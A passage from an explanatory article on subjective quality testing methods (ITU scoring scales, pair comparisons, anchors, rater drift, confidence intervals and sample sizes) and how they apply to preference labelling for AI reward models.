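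The researchers encoded three clips in 67 versions. They collected 1,608 single scores on a nine-point scale from 24 raters and 1,650 pair choices from 30 raters. Five experts also said which resolution they preferred at each bit rate. In the two clips where the experts saw 4K overtake, the results were:

| Bit rate at which 4K overtakes 1080p | Experts | Pair comparisons | Single scores |
|---|---|---|---|
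| Clip 2 | 11.9 Mbit/s | 12.7 Mbit/s | 19.5 Mbit/s |
| Clip 3 | 7.2 Mbit/s | 6.6 Mbit/s | 14.0 Mbit/s |

A service that followed the single scores would have kept sending 1080p to viewers whose connections could already carry a better-looking 4K picture. The experts identified eight switching points between neighbouring resolutions, and pair comparison came closer to six of them than the single scores did. But the test somewhat favoured pair comparison. The experts were comparing resolutions too, so their method resembled pair comparison more than scoring. The software also picked the most informative pairs, while the single scores were spread evenly over all 67 versions, including many far from a switching point.

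### When single scores are better

Scoring n items takes n judgements per rater, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, which is 28 for eight test conditions and 4,950 for a hundred. Sorting reduces the number of comparisons to roughly n log₂ n, or about 660 for a hundred items.

Sorting assumes that preferences are transitive. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the program infers that the rater prefers A to C without showing the rater that pair. Raters often break this rule, and Mantiuk and colleagues note that circular choices are common when images are similar. In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) adds that a vague criterion can also lead to circular choices, because a rater may judge one pair of sentences on grammar and the next on fluency. "Which answer is better?" is a vague criterion, so inferred choices are riskier for chatbot answers than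 for compressed photographs. Amidei suggests checking each rater's consistency on a sample first.

The growth in the number of pairs matters little for training a reward model, because developers compare only a handful of outputs per prompt and never need a complete ranking. It does matter in evaluation, when a developer wants to rank dozens of models.

A more serious weakness for AI is that a choice does not show whether either output is good. Two answers that deserve scores of 2 and 1 produce the same preference label as two that deserve 5 and 4. If both answers to a medical question recommend a dangerous dose, the rater may pick the more clearly written one, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. Scores also let a developer compare different kinds of prompt and find, for example, that legal answers are much worse than cooking answers, which choices between answers to the same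 prompt cannot show.

Scores are an imperfect measure of absolute quality, because they shift with the quality of the other items in the session. But even a rough score can show that both outputs in a pair are bad, which a choice between them would hide.

### Ratings and rankings of the same outputs

A developer who wants both an accurate ranking of outputs and a measure of how good each one is could collect both scores and comparisons. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes an early test of how well the two agree. Human raters scored answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time, on a scale of 1 to 7, and separately chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether the scores and the choices favoured the same answer.

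| Verdicts from scores and from choices | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties in both | 40.6% |
| A tie in one and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

About 33% of the verdicts would have matched by chance. The paper became known for finding that scores and choices disagree about 60% of the time. Outright reversals make up less than a quarter of those disagreements, and ties cause most of the rest. The ties are unsurprising because the scale allowed only whole numbers and about 80% of the scores were above 4.

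Much of the disagreement between scores and choices may also come from differences between raters rather than from the format. Bansal and colleagues separately compared one rater's choice with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scores and choices in the table above agree about as often, at 63.1% when ties are counted the same way.

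The study also tested whether the format affects the trained model. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied scores to train one reward model and choices to train another, and each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. Human raters judged the picks against answers from another model. When the raters chose between answers, training on choices had raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on scores had raised it by 5.3. When they scored the answers, the gains were 4.3 points for choices and 5.0 for scores. A developer who trains and evaluates in the same format may therefore overestimate what that format adds. The lead for scores in the second comparison is weak evidence that the ranking reverses, since a gap of 0.7 points is well within chance for 553 instructions.

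More recent work treats scores and choices as complementary. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 art experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects, such as brushwork and composition. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared about half of all possible pairs of them, with ties allowed. The researchers measured agreement among experts with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.795 for rankings from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings from scores. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave 3,750 scores, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

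Zhao and colleagues then combined the two. They chose paintings whose scores the experts agreed on and used these as anchors to convert the ranking into scores:

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aq + b)))

Here q is a painting's strength estimated from the comparisons, and the constants a and b are chosen to make the anchors' converted scores match the experts' scores as closely as possible. The comparisons mostly determine the paintings' order, and the anchors determine what a score of 2 or 4 means. To check the result, the researchers estimated the strengths with two different statistical methods. The final scores from the two methods differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 points without them.

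For preference labelling, this suggests collecting comparisons for most outputs and having several raters score each output in a small sample. However, the experts in the painting study shared an artistic tradition with explicit criteria, and raters of open-ended text may agree on too few anchors.

### Ties, strength and two bad outputs

A forced choice has no tie button. If a rater sees no difference and the outputs are randomly assigned to sides, the guesses average out to 50%, which is the correct result for equal outputs. If there is a faint difference, guesses will favor the better output, and a tie button would lose that information. Forced choice is therefore well suited to outputs of nearly equal quality. However, a rater with no preference may choose by length or formatting, and those choices do not average out.

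Allowing ties makes it necessary to decide what to do with them. Bansal and colleagues dropped tied pairs before training the reward model that learned from choices, although GPT-3.5-Turbo had called 47% of the pairs equal. Counting a tie as half a win for each output keeps the information, because the loss is then smallest when the reward model gives both outputs the same score. Zhao and colleagues used an extension of Bradley-Terry by Davidson, which gives ties a probability of their own:

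P(tie) = ν√(p_A p_B) / (p_A + p_B + ν√(p_A p_B))

The constant ν reflects how readily raters call a tie. If ν is 1, they call a tie a third of the time when two outputs have equal rewards, and 24% of the time when one output's reward is higher by 2.

Raters disagree about when two outputs are close enough to call a tie. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs of responses that an AI judge had also compared. When neither the speaker nor the AI judge called a tie, they picked the same winner in 88 to 93% of cases, so much of their disagreement was over whether to call a tie. Instructions should define a tie, for instance as a pair where the user would be equally happy with either output. A tie button also makes it easier to detect random clicking from inconsistent choices. Amidei calculates that random clicking gives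 a consistent order for 75% of triples without a tie button, compared with 48% with one.

Grades of strength seem to offer extra information at little cost. A developer can use them by requiring the reward model to give a clear winner a larger lead. With a margin m, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B − m)))

Suppose the winner scores 1 higher than the loser. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. If the rater said "much better" and the developer sets the margin m to 1 for that grade, the loss is 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. But one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and this difference does not cancel out. To correct for it, Mantiuk and colleagues divided each rater's grades by that rater's overall spread, but they still found no benefit over simple choices. A developer should use a pilot sample to check that other raters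 agree with strong preferences more often than with slight ones.

A "both bad" button addresses the missing level more directly. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compared synthetic voices in Indian languages, raters could choose either voice, "both good" or "both bad". The software locked this choice before showing them questions about six specific qualities, so they could not change the overall verdict to fit their detailed answers. In preference labelling, reward model training can count "both good" and "both bad" as ties, while the developer separately tracks how often each kind of prompt produces two bad outputs. The prompts with the most "both bad" answers are good candidates for expert-written examples, because the model cannot learn what a good answer looks like from a choice between two bad ones.

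### Substitutes for a reference

For some prompts, a developer can pay an expert to write an answer and use it as the reference. This helps most with facts, since a rater who sees the correct diagnosis or a working program can spot errors they might otherwise miss. Unlike the undamaged original in a video test, though, an expert answer may be worse than the model's. The DSIS scale cannot record this because its top grade is "imperceptible". A DSCQS-style test can, because the rater scores both answers without knowing which is the expert's, and may score the model's higher. Hiding which answer is the expert's also stops raters from marking down a good output for taking a different approach, but they can then no longer rely on the expert answer to find errors.

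Raters can also compare two outputs while seeing a reference. The international standard 29170-3 (ISO/IEC, 2026) uses this method for images with very little compression damage. Raters see the source image with two compressed versions and say which version differs more from the source. With text, the question would need to change, because the output that differs more from an expert's answer is not necessarily worse. Raters could instead see two outputs beside a list of facts that the expert considers essential, and choose the better output with those facts in mind.

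Raters can compare each model's output with that of a fixed baseline model, which is inexpensive to generate and available for every prompt. The InstructGPT researchers measured win rates this way, as did Bansal and colleagues. Comparing 20 models with one baseline takes 20 sets of comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. But if two models and the baseline are of similar quality, ranking the two through the baseline takes about four times as many labels as comparing them directly. This is because both win rates contain error and each rests on only half the labels.

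A baseline also goes out of date. Once a model leads it by 3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, gaining another 1 raises the win rate only from 95% to 98%, so further progress is hard to see. The developer then needs a stronger baseline, and should compare it directly with the old one so that both sets of results can be placed on the same scale.

A fixed pool of outputs is less vulnerable to this because it can include weak, middling and strong examples. In another part of their work, Zhao and colleagues had an AI model compare every pair among 50 paintings, then compare each new painting with ten of the 50. This took about 31,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of paintings would have taken 4.5 million. Such a pool works when all items can be judged on the same question, such as how well a painting is composed. Chatbot answers are only comparable if they respond to the same prompt, so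 a developer would need a separate pool for each prompt. That is practical for a fixed evaluation set but not for training prompts that change every week.

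## Do scores from different sessions mean the same thing?

ITU warns against comparing scores from different sessions, because scores from most of its methods vary with the range of quality in the session. A developer makes the same kind of comparison when comparing one model's average score from March with its successor's from September. Raters tend to spread their scores over whatever they see. If every clip is good, the least good ones get low scores, and if most clips are bad, a mediocre one can get a 4. The order of the clips also matters, since a badly damaged clip may score lower than usual when it follows a run of lightly damaged ones.

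### Keeping the range constant

ITU's main remedy is to show the full range of quality in each session. For DSIS, where raters grade damage from 5 (least) to 1 (most), laboratories should choose the damage so that most raters use every grade and the average of all scores is close to 3. For example, if a pilot test of eight bit rates averages 4.4, the engineer should replace some of the high bit rates with lower ones. Laboratories must publish the average so readers can see whether the material was mostly good or bad. If a system has no setting that makes its output worse, ITU suggests adding clips with similar-looking damage or using a different method, such as DSCQS.

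A laboratory that can't cover the full range can add anchors from both ends of the scale. It can present them as examples of the extremes or mix them into the session unannounced. For DSIS, the ITU also says the instructions must not imply that the worst clip in the session deserves the lowest grade.

Open anchors can themselves bias scores, a problem that hidden anchors avoid. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) describes a listening test in which one group of raters heard the word "anchors" during training. This group scored muffled recordings much lower when they served as anchors than when they appeared among other muffled recordings. The paper attributes the difference to the word, although the surrounding recordings also differed.

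Another approach is to control which samples appear together on each screen. In *A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish* (2025), 92 raters heard synthetic voices in groups of five and could compare them before scoring. The researchers used a pilot study to help put a wide range of quality into every group.

### The four-laboratory study

BT.500 summarizes an experiment in which four laboratories in different countries studied context effects. They compressed video with MPEG and reduced its horizontal resolution, then tested it with DSIS, DSCQS and a comparison method. For each method, they used two series of clips that shared four basic test conditions. One series also had six weakly damaged conditions, and the other had six strongly damaged ones. The laboratories checked whether two of the basic conditions scored differently in the two series.

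With DSIS and the comparison method, the same condition tended to score lower when most of the damage in a session was weak and higher when most of it was strong. The shift was largest with the version of DSIS that shows both clips twice. With DSCQS, the laboratories' combined results showed no context effect. VQEG later chose DSCQS for a trial of television quality metrics partly for this reason.

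DSCQS scores are probably stable across sessions because raters also score a hidden, undamaged reference in every pair. If raters score both clips five points higher in one session, the difference between the two scores stays the same. If they double the distances between their scores, the difference doubles too, but the undamaged clip in every pair may stop them from stretching the scale to fit a session of bad clips. In DSIS, raters score only the processed clip, so there is no reference score to subtract to remove a shift.

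The comparison result suggests that preference labels may have the same problem, because the effect occurred even when raters saw two items together. Raters can stretch the meaning of "much better" on ITU's comparison scale just as they stretch the meaning of "good".

### Synthetic speech

ITU's summary gives the direction of these shifts but not their size. Researchers have measured the size for synthetic speech, which is closer to the output of a chatbot or video generator because a program creates it from text.

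In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) use "range-equalizing bias" to mean raters' tendency to use the whole scale regardless of the material. They began with an existing test in which 304 raters scored 187 systems, a few of which were recordings of real people. They then ran four new tests with 200 raters in total, keeping roughly the best half of the systems each time.

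| Systems in the test | Raters | Largest fall in a system's MOS | Rank correlation with the original test, top 11 systems | Significant differences among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | – | – | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 25 |

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any sample from the top 11 systems, but raters who heard only those 11 systems gave many 1s. They still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

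Cooper and Yamagishi did not ask the new raters to score all 187 systems, so harsher raters may explain part of the drop in scores. They probably don't explain all of it, because some of the best systems scored up to 0.15 higher than before. The low rank correlation in the last row is less worrying than it looks, because most of the original order was uncertain. Only two of the 55 pairs among the top 11 systems differed significantly in the original test, and both pairs kept their order in the new tests.

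The last column shows the drawback of a wide range, which is that raters who also have to score very bad systems have little of the scale left for distinguishing the good ones. This happened at the 2023 Blizzard Challenge, a regular evaluation of speech systems. According to *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023), the two baseline systems scored so low that they compressed the scores of the best entries, and a separate test was needed to compare the top three or four. A developer who wants to distinguish systems of similar quality should therefore test only those systems together, although the scores will not be comparable with those from a broader test.

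Older systems also score lower when tested with better ones. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) retested the best example of each older technique from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern systems. The older systems' scores dropped a full point from 2013. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the older systems stayed in the same order, but that a significant difference between two of them disappeared. Le Maguer and colleagues later ran four experiments on the same question and found that both better and worse competitors affect a system's MOS, according to ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*.

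This may be why Tacotron 2, a well-known speech system, seems to have got worse. Cooper and Yamagishi list published scores of 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022, but stress that the raters, sentences and versions of the system all differed. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) tell reviewers that MOS values from separate tests cannot be meaningfully compared. Researchers who want to show that their system is better than a rival should include the rival in their own test.

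### Linking one test to the next

Including every earlier system in each new test soon becomes impractical, but a few can link one test to the next. *The Blizzard Challenge 2009* (King and Karaiskos, 2009) included three systems from previous years as benchmarks. King and Karaiskos advise against comparing absolute scores across years, but think a system's rank relative to the benchmarks may be comparable. When one team asked to withdraw after the listening test, the organizers removed its name but kept its scores, because its samples had affected how raters scored the other systems.

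Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, use fixed anchors to adjust the scores themselves. In a standard MUSHRA test, raters score several versions of a recording side by side from 0 to 100, with a hidden reference and at least one low-quality anchor among them. The standard allows at most 12 versions. MUSHRA-1S tests one system at a time, always with the same reference and anchor. If later raters score these two differently, a straight-line adjustment can return them to their original values:

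adjusted score = A₀ + (x − A₁)(R₀ − A₀) / (R₁ − A₁)

Here x is the system's new score, A₀ and R₀ are the original average scores of the anchor and the reference, and A₁ and R₁ are their averages in the new test. Suppose the anchor and reference originally averaged 40 and 90, and now average 25 and 95. A system that scores 60 in the new test gets an adjusted score of 40 + 35 × 50/70 = 65. Without the adjustment, a developer would have thought it was worse than an older system that scored 62 in the original test.

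In one experiment with four speech codecs, Lechler and Balić's adjusted scores came within 0.53 points of those from a standard MUSHRA test. In another, the choice of anchor changed the ranking. The codec Stablecodec scored below the codec ESC when the anchor was speech compressed to 6 kbit/s, but above it when the anchor was speech at 9 kbit/s. Lechler and Balić could not fully explain the reversal. They recommend choosing an anchor and a reference that closely bracket the expected range of quality.

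Even good anchors do not keep the scale completely constant. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores shifted with the proportion of good and bad samples, although the anchors stayed the same.

### Preference labels from different months

AI developers often collect preference labels in batches and improve the model between batches, so the range of quality keeps changing. A simple choice between two outputs is fairly well protected from this change, because if raters become stricter towards both outputs, the effect cancels out, just as a rater's bias does.

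Grades of preference strength are less protected from shifts between sessions. Suppose raters say "much better" when the gap between two outputs feels larger than 1.5 points, and "slightly better" below that. In an early batch with outputs of very mixed quality, a gap of 1.2 points feels like 1.2 and counts as "slightly better". In a later batch, all the outputs are good and raters pay more attention to small differences, so every gap feels 1.5 times as large. The same pair now feels 1.8 points apart and counts as "much better".

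This matters when the grade determines how the developer uses a label. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta trained only on pairs in the top two grades. If raters start using "better", the lower of those two, for smaller gaps, closer pairs enter the training data even though the rule has not changed.

Trends in the grades are also hard to interpret. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Over time, many more pairs received grades such as "negligibly better" or "unsure", and fewer received "significantly better". Meta attributes this to improving models, which produced more evenly matched answers. That is plausible, but Meta also added raters and longer conversations over the same period. If raters began to give small differences stronger grades as the gaps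 narrowed, the answers became even more alike than the grades suggest.

Raters' choices can drift if they change what they look for. Raters who liked emojis in the first hundred answers may be tired of them by the thousandth. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models for Meta's social chatbots on successive batches of labels. The model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the choices in the September batch of prerecorded conversations, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. For live conversations, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%, about the same as guessing.

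Nie and colleagues attribute the near-random results to changes in the material or the difficulty of the task. They argue that labels from different months remain compatible because the guidelines hardly changed. In support, a reward model trained on all the batches up to December predicted the September labels for prerecorded conversations slightly better than the original one, at 74.2%. The labels in different batches therefore do not flatly contradict one another. But the conversations and answers also changed between batches, and a large model can learn one pattern for the old material and another for the new, so raters might still have labelled the same pair differently in September and December.

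### A worked example with anchor pairs

To find out, the developer has to show raters the same pairs again. Suppose a developer picks 500 pairs from the January batch, stores the exact text of both outputs, and mixes them unannounced into every later batch. By June, the labels look like this:

| Share of pairs graded "much better" | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 anchor pairs | 20% | 30% |
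| New pairs in the batch | 25% | 25% |

The anchor pairs are identical in both months, so the rise from 20% to 30% comes from the raters, the instructions or the surrounding pairs. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 15 percentage points. With only 100 anchor pairs, the interval would include zero. With no anchor pairs, the gaps between outputs would seem not to have changed.

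The developer can convert the June result to January's standard using odds, which are the share of "much better" grades divided by the share of all other grades. For the anchor pairs, the odds rose from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.30/0.70 = 0.43, a factor of 1.71. The new June pairs have odds of 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. Dividing by 1.71 gives odds of 0.19, so by January's standard about 16% of the new pairs (0.19/1.19) deserve "much better", and the outputs have become more alike. The uncertainty in the anchor labels alone puts the corrected share between about 13% and 21%.

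This calculation assumes that the drift multiplies the odds by the same factor for new pairs as for anchor pairs. It corrects the batch only as a whole and doesn't show which June labels would have been different in January. If the developer trains with margins, the simplest response is to give "much better" a smaller margin in the June batch.

The anchor pairs can also reveal drift in the choices if the developer knows how often raters disagree without drift. Suppose two groups of raters label the anchor pairs in January and pick different winners in 22% of them. If the January and June winners also differ in about 22%, there is no sign of drift. If they differ in 35%, the raters are probably applying different criteria, and rescaling won't help. The developer should then check what the new winners have in common, such as being shorter, and decide whether the old labels still describe what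 users want.

No published RLHF pipeline appears to relabel a fixed set of pairs in every batch. Nie and colleagues rely on stable guidelines instead, but they adjusted those guidelines after one version of the chatbot overused emojis. With anchor pairs, they could have measured how much that adjustment changed the labels. A developer who has no anchor pairs can still take old pairs from each batch and have one panel label them together. The US telecommunications agency NTIA similarly combined video clips from six earlier experiments in a single new test. After processing, the new scores correlated highly with the originals.

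Lechler and Balić's results suggest that anchor pairs should be close in quality to the current outputs, so the developer has to replace some as the model improves but keep enough old ones to link the batches. Prompts about current events make poor anchors because the correct answer may change. Each rater should see a given pair only once, since someone who remembers it may repeat the earlier label. The same anchor pairs can also link labels from two suppliers, which is useful because ITU reports systematic differences between laboratories, possibly due to differences in raters' skill.

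Correcting drift is not always desirable. Lechler and Balić point out that people's expectations rise as they get used to better systems. If users have become more demanding since January, the June labels are the better guide for training, and the January scale is useful mainly for measuring progress.

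## How many ratings does a reliable result need?

Raters who use the scale the same way still disagree about individual clips, so a second panel of the same size would produce slightly different mean scores. A confidence interval shows how large that difference is likely to be. Its width depends on how much the raters disagree and how many there are, so an engineer can estimate it before hiring anyone.

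### The BT.500 interval

Suppose N raters score a clip and their mean score is m. The standard deviation S measures how far the individual scores u_i spread around the mean:

S = √[((u_1 − m)² + … + (u_N − m)²) / (N − 1)]

If the scores are independent, the mean of N scores has a standard deviation of S/√N. Averages of many independent scores also follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. This gives the interval in BT.500:

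m ± 1.96 S/√N

Robitza's *Number of Subjects Calculator*, an undated planning tool on VQEG's website, lists 0.8 to 1.0 as typical values of S on a five-point scale. With S = 0.8, the interval is ±0.32 for 24 raters and ±0.40 for 15. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so halving it from ±0.32 to ±0.16 would take four times as many raters, or 96.

In a small panel, S itself is uncertain, so 1.96 is slightly too low. *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values* (Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues, 2018) notes that another ITU recommendation calls for Student's t-distribution when there are fewer than 30 scores. Using it replaces 1.96 with 2.07 for 24 raters and 2.14 for 15, which widens the intervals to ±0.34 and ±0.44.

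BT.500 requires at least 15 raters unless the chosen method has a different minimum. A laboratory may use fewer for exploratory work but must call the study "informal". ITU does not derive the number 15 from a formula. It says the number needed depends on how sensitive and reliable the method is and on how large a difference the engineer expects, so 15 raters can still be too few.

Telling two clips apart is harder than scoring one, because both means contain error. If the errors are independent and ratings have a standard deviation S of 0.8, the gap between the means has to exceed 1.96 S√(2/N) to be significant, which is 0.45 for 24 raters and 0.57 for 15. Measured values are close to these. *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)* (Pérez, Janowski and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of 60 tests that looked for the gap at which nearly all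 pairs of clips differ significantly. That gap was about 0.5 for 24 raters, 0.7 for 15, 1.1 for 9 and 1.5 for 6. An observed gap of 0.6 would therefore usually be significant with 24 raters but often not with 15. *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons* (Pinson, 2023), a later analysis of about 90 datasets, reports that reducing the required gap to 0.3 would take far more raters than laboratories normally use.

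### Scores near the ends of the scale

The BT.500 formula assumes a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so its confidence interval can extend past the top of a five-point scale. If 14 of 15 raters give a clip a 5 and one gives it a 4, the interval for the true mean runs from 4.80 to 5.06. If all 15 give it a 5, S is zero and the interval has no width, even though a larger panel might include someone who gives it a 4.

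Hoßfeld and colleagues tested how much this matters by running 200 simulations of ratings for 101 test conditions with known true means. The 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true mean 92% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time for the worst condition. Across all conditions, 8% of intervals ran past an end of the scale. The researchers say that cutting off the part above 5 is not a valid correction.

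They recommend methods made for counting successes. A score from 1 to 5 becomes zero to four successes out of four, so 15 raters supply 60 trials. In the example above, 59 of the 60 are successes, and the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives 4.64 to just under 5.00. If all the raters give a 5, it gives 4.76 to 5. In the simulation, this method's interval contained the true mean at least 93% of the time for every condition. When raters agreed closely and avoided the ends of the scale, its intervals averaged 0.87 points wide, compared with 0.48 for the normal formula. However, the normal formula still failed badly for some conditions.

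The spread also changes along the scale, so the same panel gives different precision for different clips. Raters can only average 5 by all agreeing, while an average of 3 leaves room for every score. Researchers often describe this with a parabola that Hoßfeld and others proposed in 2011:

variance = a(MOS − 1)(5 − MOS)

A single number, a, describes how much raters disagree across a whole test. It would be 1 if they gave only 1s and 5s. If the standard deviation S is 0.8 in the middle of the scale, a is 0.16. With the same a, S falls to 0.53 at a MOS of 4.5, so the confidence interval for 24 raters narrows from ±0.32 to ±0.21.

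Pieper and Voran (2026), in *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances*, fitted this parabola to 16 sets of speech, image and video ratings and found values of a from 0.145 to 0.255. They also point out that any value below 0.25 predicts something impossible near the ends of the scale. To average 4.9 with whole-number scores, raters must disagree at least a little. The least they can disagree is for 90% to give a 5 and 10% to give a 4, which is a variance of 0.09. The parabola fitted to VQEG's high-definition tests, with a = 0.188, predicts 0.073. Pieper and Voran therefore multiply by a second parabola:

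variance = (MOS − 1)(5 − MOS)(w_1(MOS − 3)² + w_0)

For the VQEG data, w_0 is 0.171 and w_1 is 0.024. An engineer planning a similar test with 24 raters can expect about ±0.33 at a MOS of 3 and ±0.25 at 4.5. The old parabola is good enough for the middle of the scale, but it overstates how precisely the best clips can be measured.

### The clips are a sample too

An engineer usually wants to know how a codec performs on television in general, not just on the five clips in the test. The ITU warns that when a test uses only a few clips, the spread of a condition's scores may reflect differences between clips more than differences between raters.

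Suppose 24 raters score a codec on five clips, and its true quality varies from clip to clip with a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating the 120 ratings as independent gives an interval of ±0.14. Including the variation between clips (and ignoring rater bias) gives

1.96 × √(0.5²/5 + 0.8²/120) = 0.46

With only five clips, the engineer should use Student's t, which would widen this interval to about ±0.65. Ten times as many raters would only reduce the first figure to ±0.44. Spreading the original 120 ratings over 20 clips, with six raters for each, would reduce it to ±0.26. The extra clips help less if the engineer is comparing two codecs that do well and badly on the same material, because much of the variation between clips then cancels out.

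Pérez and colleagues report that using too few clips misled laboratories studying how picture quality and sound quality combine into an overall impression. Of thirteen experiments, the eight that used only one or two source videos reached conflicting conclusions, while the five that used between five and ten agreed.

Speech researchers spread their ratings across more recordings than video engineers do. Pinson reports that speech tests often have only six or eight listeners per recording, and that researchers average over all the recordings of a system. One private dataset has 8 ratings per recording but 512 per test condition. This works because different voices and sentences give similar scores. A video codec's score depends heavily on the scene, so video engineers also want a reliable score for each clip.

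### False differences

A significance test at the usual 5% level finds a difference between two identical systems one time in 20. Eight test conditions make 28 pairs, so an engineer who tested every pair would expect 1.4 "significant" differences even if all eight were equally good.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, each has to be significant at the 0.05% level, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.48. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of raters needed is proportional to (z + 0.84)², where z is this cut-off and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. Raising z from 1.96 to 3.48 therefore requires about 2.4 times as many raters.

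*Statistical quality of experience analysis* (Brunnström and Barkowsky, 2018) concludes that 15 raters are unlikely to be enough once a test controls for multiple comparisons, and that VQEG's usual 24 are more likely to be enough. According to Pérez and colleagues' account of that work, a test with 24 raters and 100 comparisons can reliably distinguish two clips only if their ratings differ by a full point, and 80 raters are needed to detect a half-point difference.

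The earlier figure, that 24 raters are enough for a gap of 0.5, differs from these because it applies to observed gaps and isn't corrected for the number of comparisons. An engineer with one planned question, such as whether a new codec is better than the current one, can use the smaller panel. Someone who searches a table of results for any significant difference needs the larger one. Deciding in advance to compare seven new codecs only with the current one, instead of comparing all eight with each other, cuts the number of comparisons from 28 to 7 without requiring extra ratings.

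Brunnström and Barkowsky also compared the t-test, which uses the size of the scores, with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only their order. The two tests gave almost the same results when there were few comparisons to correct for, but the t-test found clearly more differences when there were many. Correcting for more comparisons makes the cut-off stricter, so the result depends more on the far tails of the distribution, where scores on a five-point scale look least like a bell curve.

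### How often laboratories agree

The formulas predict the results of repeating a test. Pinson looked at actual repeats, using 88 comparisons between laboratories that had run the same test. For each pair of clips, a laboratory's ratings could show that clip A was significantly better, that clip B was significantly better, or that there was no significant difference.

On average, two laboratories reached opposite conclusions for 0.15% of pairs, and Pinson gives 0.31% as the expected worst case. A rate above 1% suggests that the laboratories differed in their methods, equipment or raters. One comparison reached 1.82%, possibly because of inverted scores or known differences in how the laboratories ran the test, and Pinson excluded it from the average. Much more often, one laboratory found a difference and the other found none, which happened for up to about 31% of pairs in tests with a wide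 range of quality. A significant result from a careful test is therefore very unlikely to be backwards, but a second panel of the same size may well fail to confirm it.

Pinson also estimated how often a single rater is right. Each simulation compared one rater's verdicts on pairs of clips with those of a panel of 24 raters from three other laboratories, using a test in which most clips were good. The panel agreed with 36% of the single rater's verdicts and disagreed with about 12%. For the remaining half or so, the panel could not tell which clip was better. When the panel did find a difference, the single rater agreed with it about three times in four.

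A preference label is also one person's judgment of two items. The raters in this simulation scored clips instead of choosing between them, and a direct choice may be more accurate. But the result gives a rough idea of how reliable a single label is when two outputs are close in quality.

### Sample sizes for choices

A choice between two outputs has only two possible values, and this makes it noisy. *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (2016) shows that a yes-or-no scale produces the greatest possible spread for any given average, equivalent to a = 1 in the parabola. If raters prefer model A with probability p, each label has variance p(1 − p). With n independent labels, the interval for a win rate is

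p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a win rate near 50%, that is about ±10 percentage points with 100 labels, ±5 with 400 and ±3 with 1,000.

To plan an evaluation, a developer also needs a reasonable chance of detecting a real preference. The number of labels needed to tell a win rate p from 50%, with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result), is approximately

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

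| True win rate | Independent labels needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

A video laboratory can often answer a question with 24 people. A developer comparing two similar models needs hundreds or thousands of labels, although one rater can supply many of them. Comparing all pairs among twenty models means 190 comparisons, and with a Bonferroni correction for that many, detecting a 60% preference takes about 500 labels per pair instead of 194.

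### What a majority vote adds

The formulas above concern a win rate over many pairs. If the developer wants to know which output is better in one particular pair, the obvious method is to ask several raters and take the majority. If each label is right with probability p and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time. Compared with a single label, two extra labels remove a bit over a quarter of the errors, and four remove a bit under half. Extra labels help less when the outputs are close, which is when they are most needed. If each rater is right 55% of the time, a majority of three is right 57.5% of the time.

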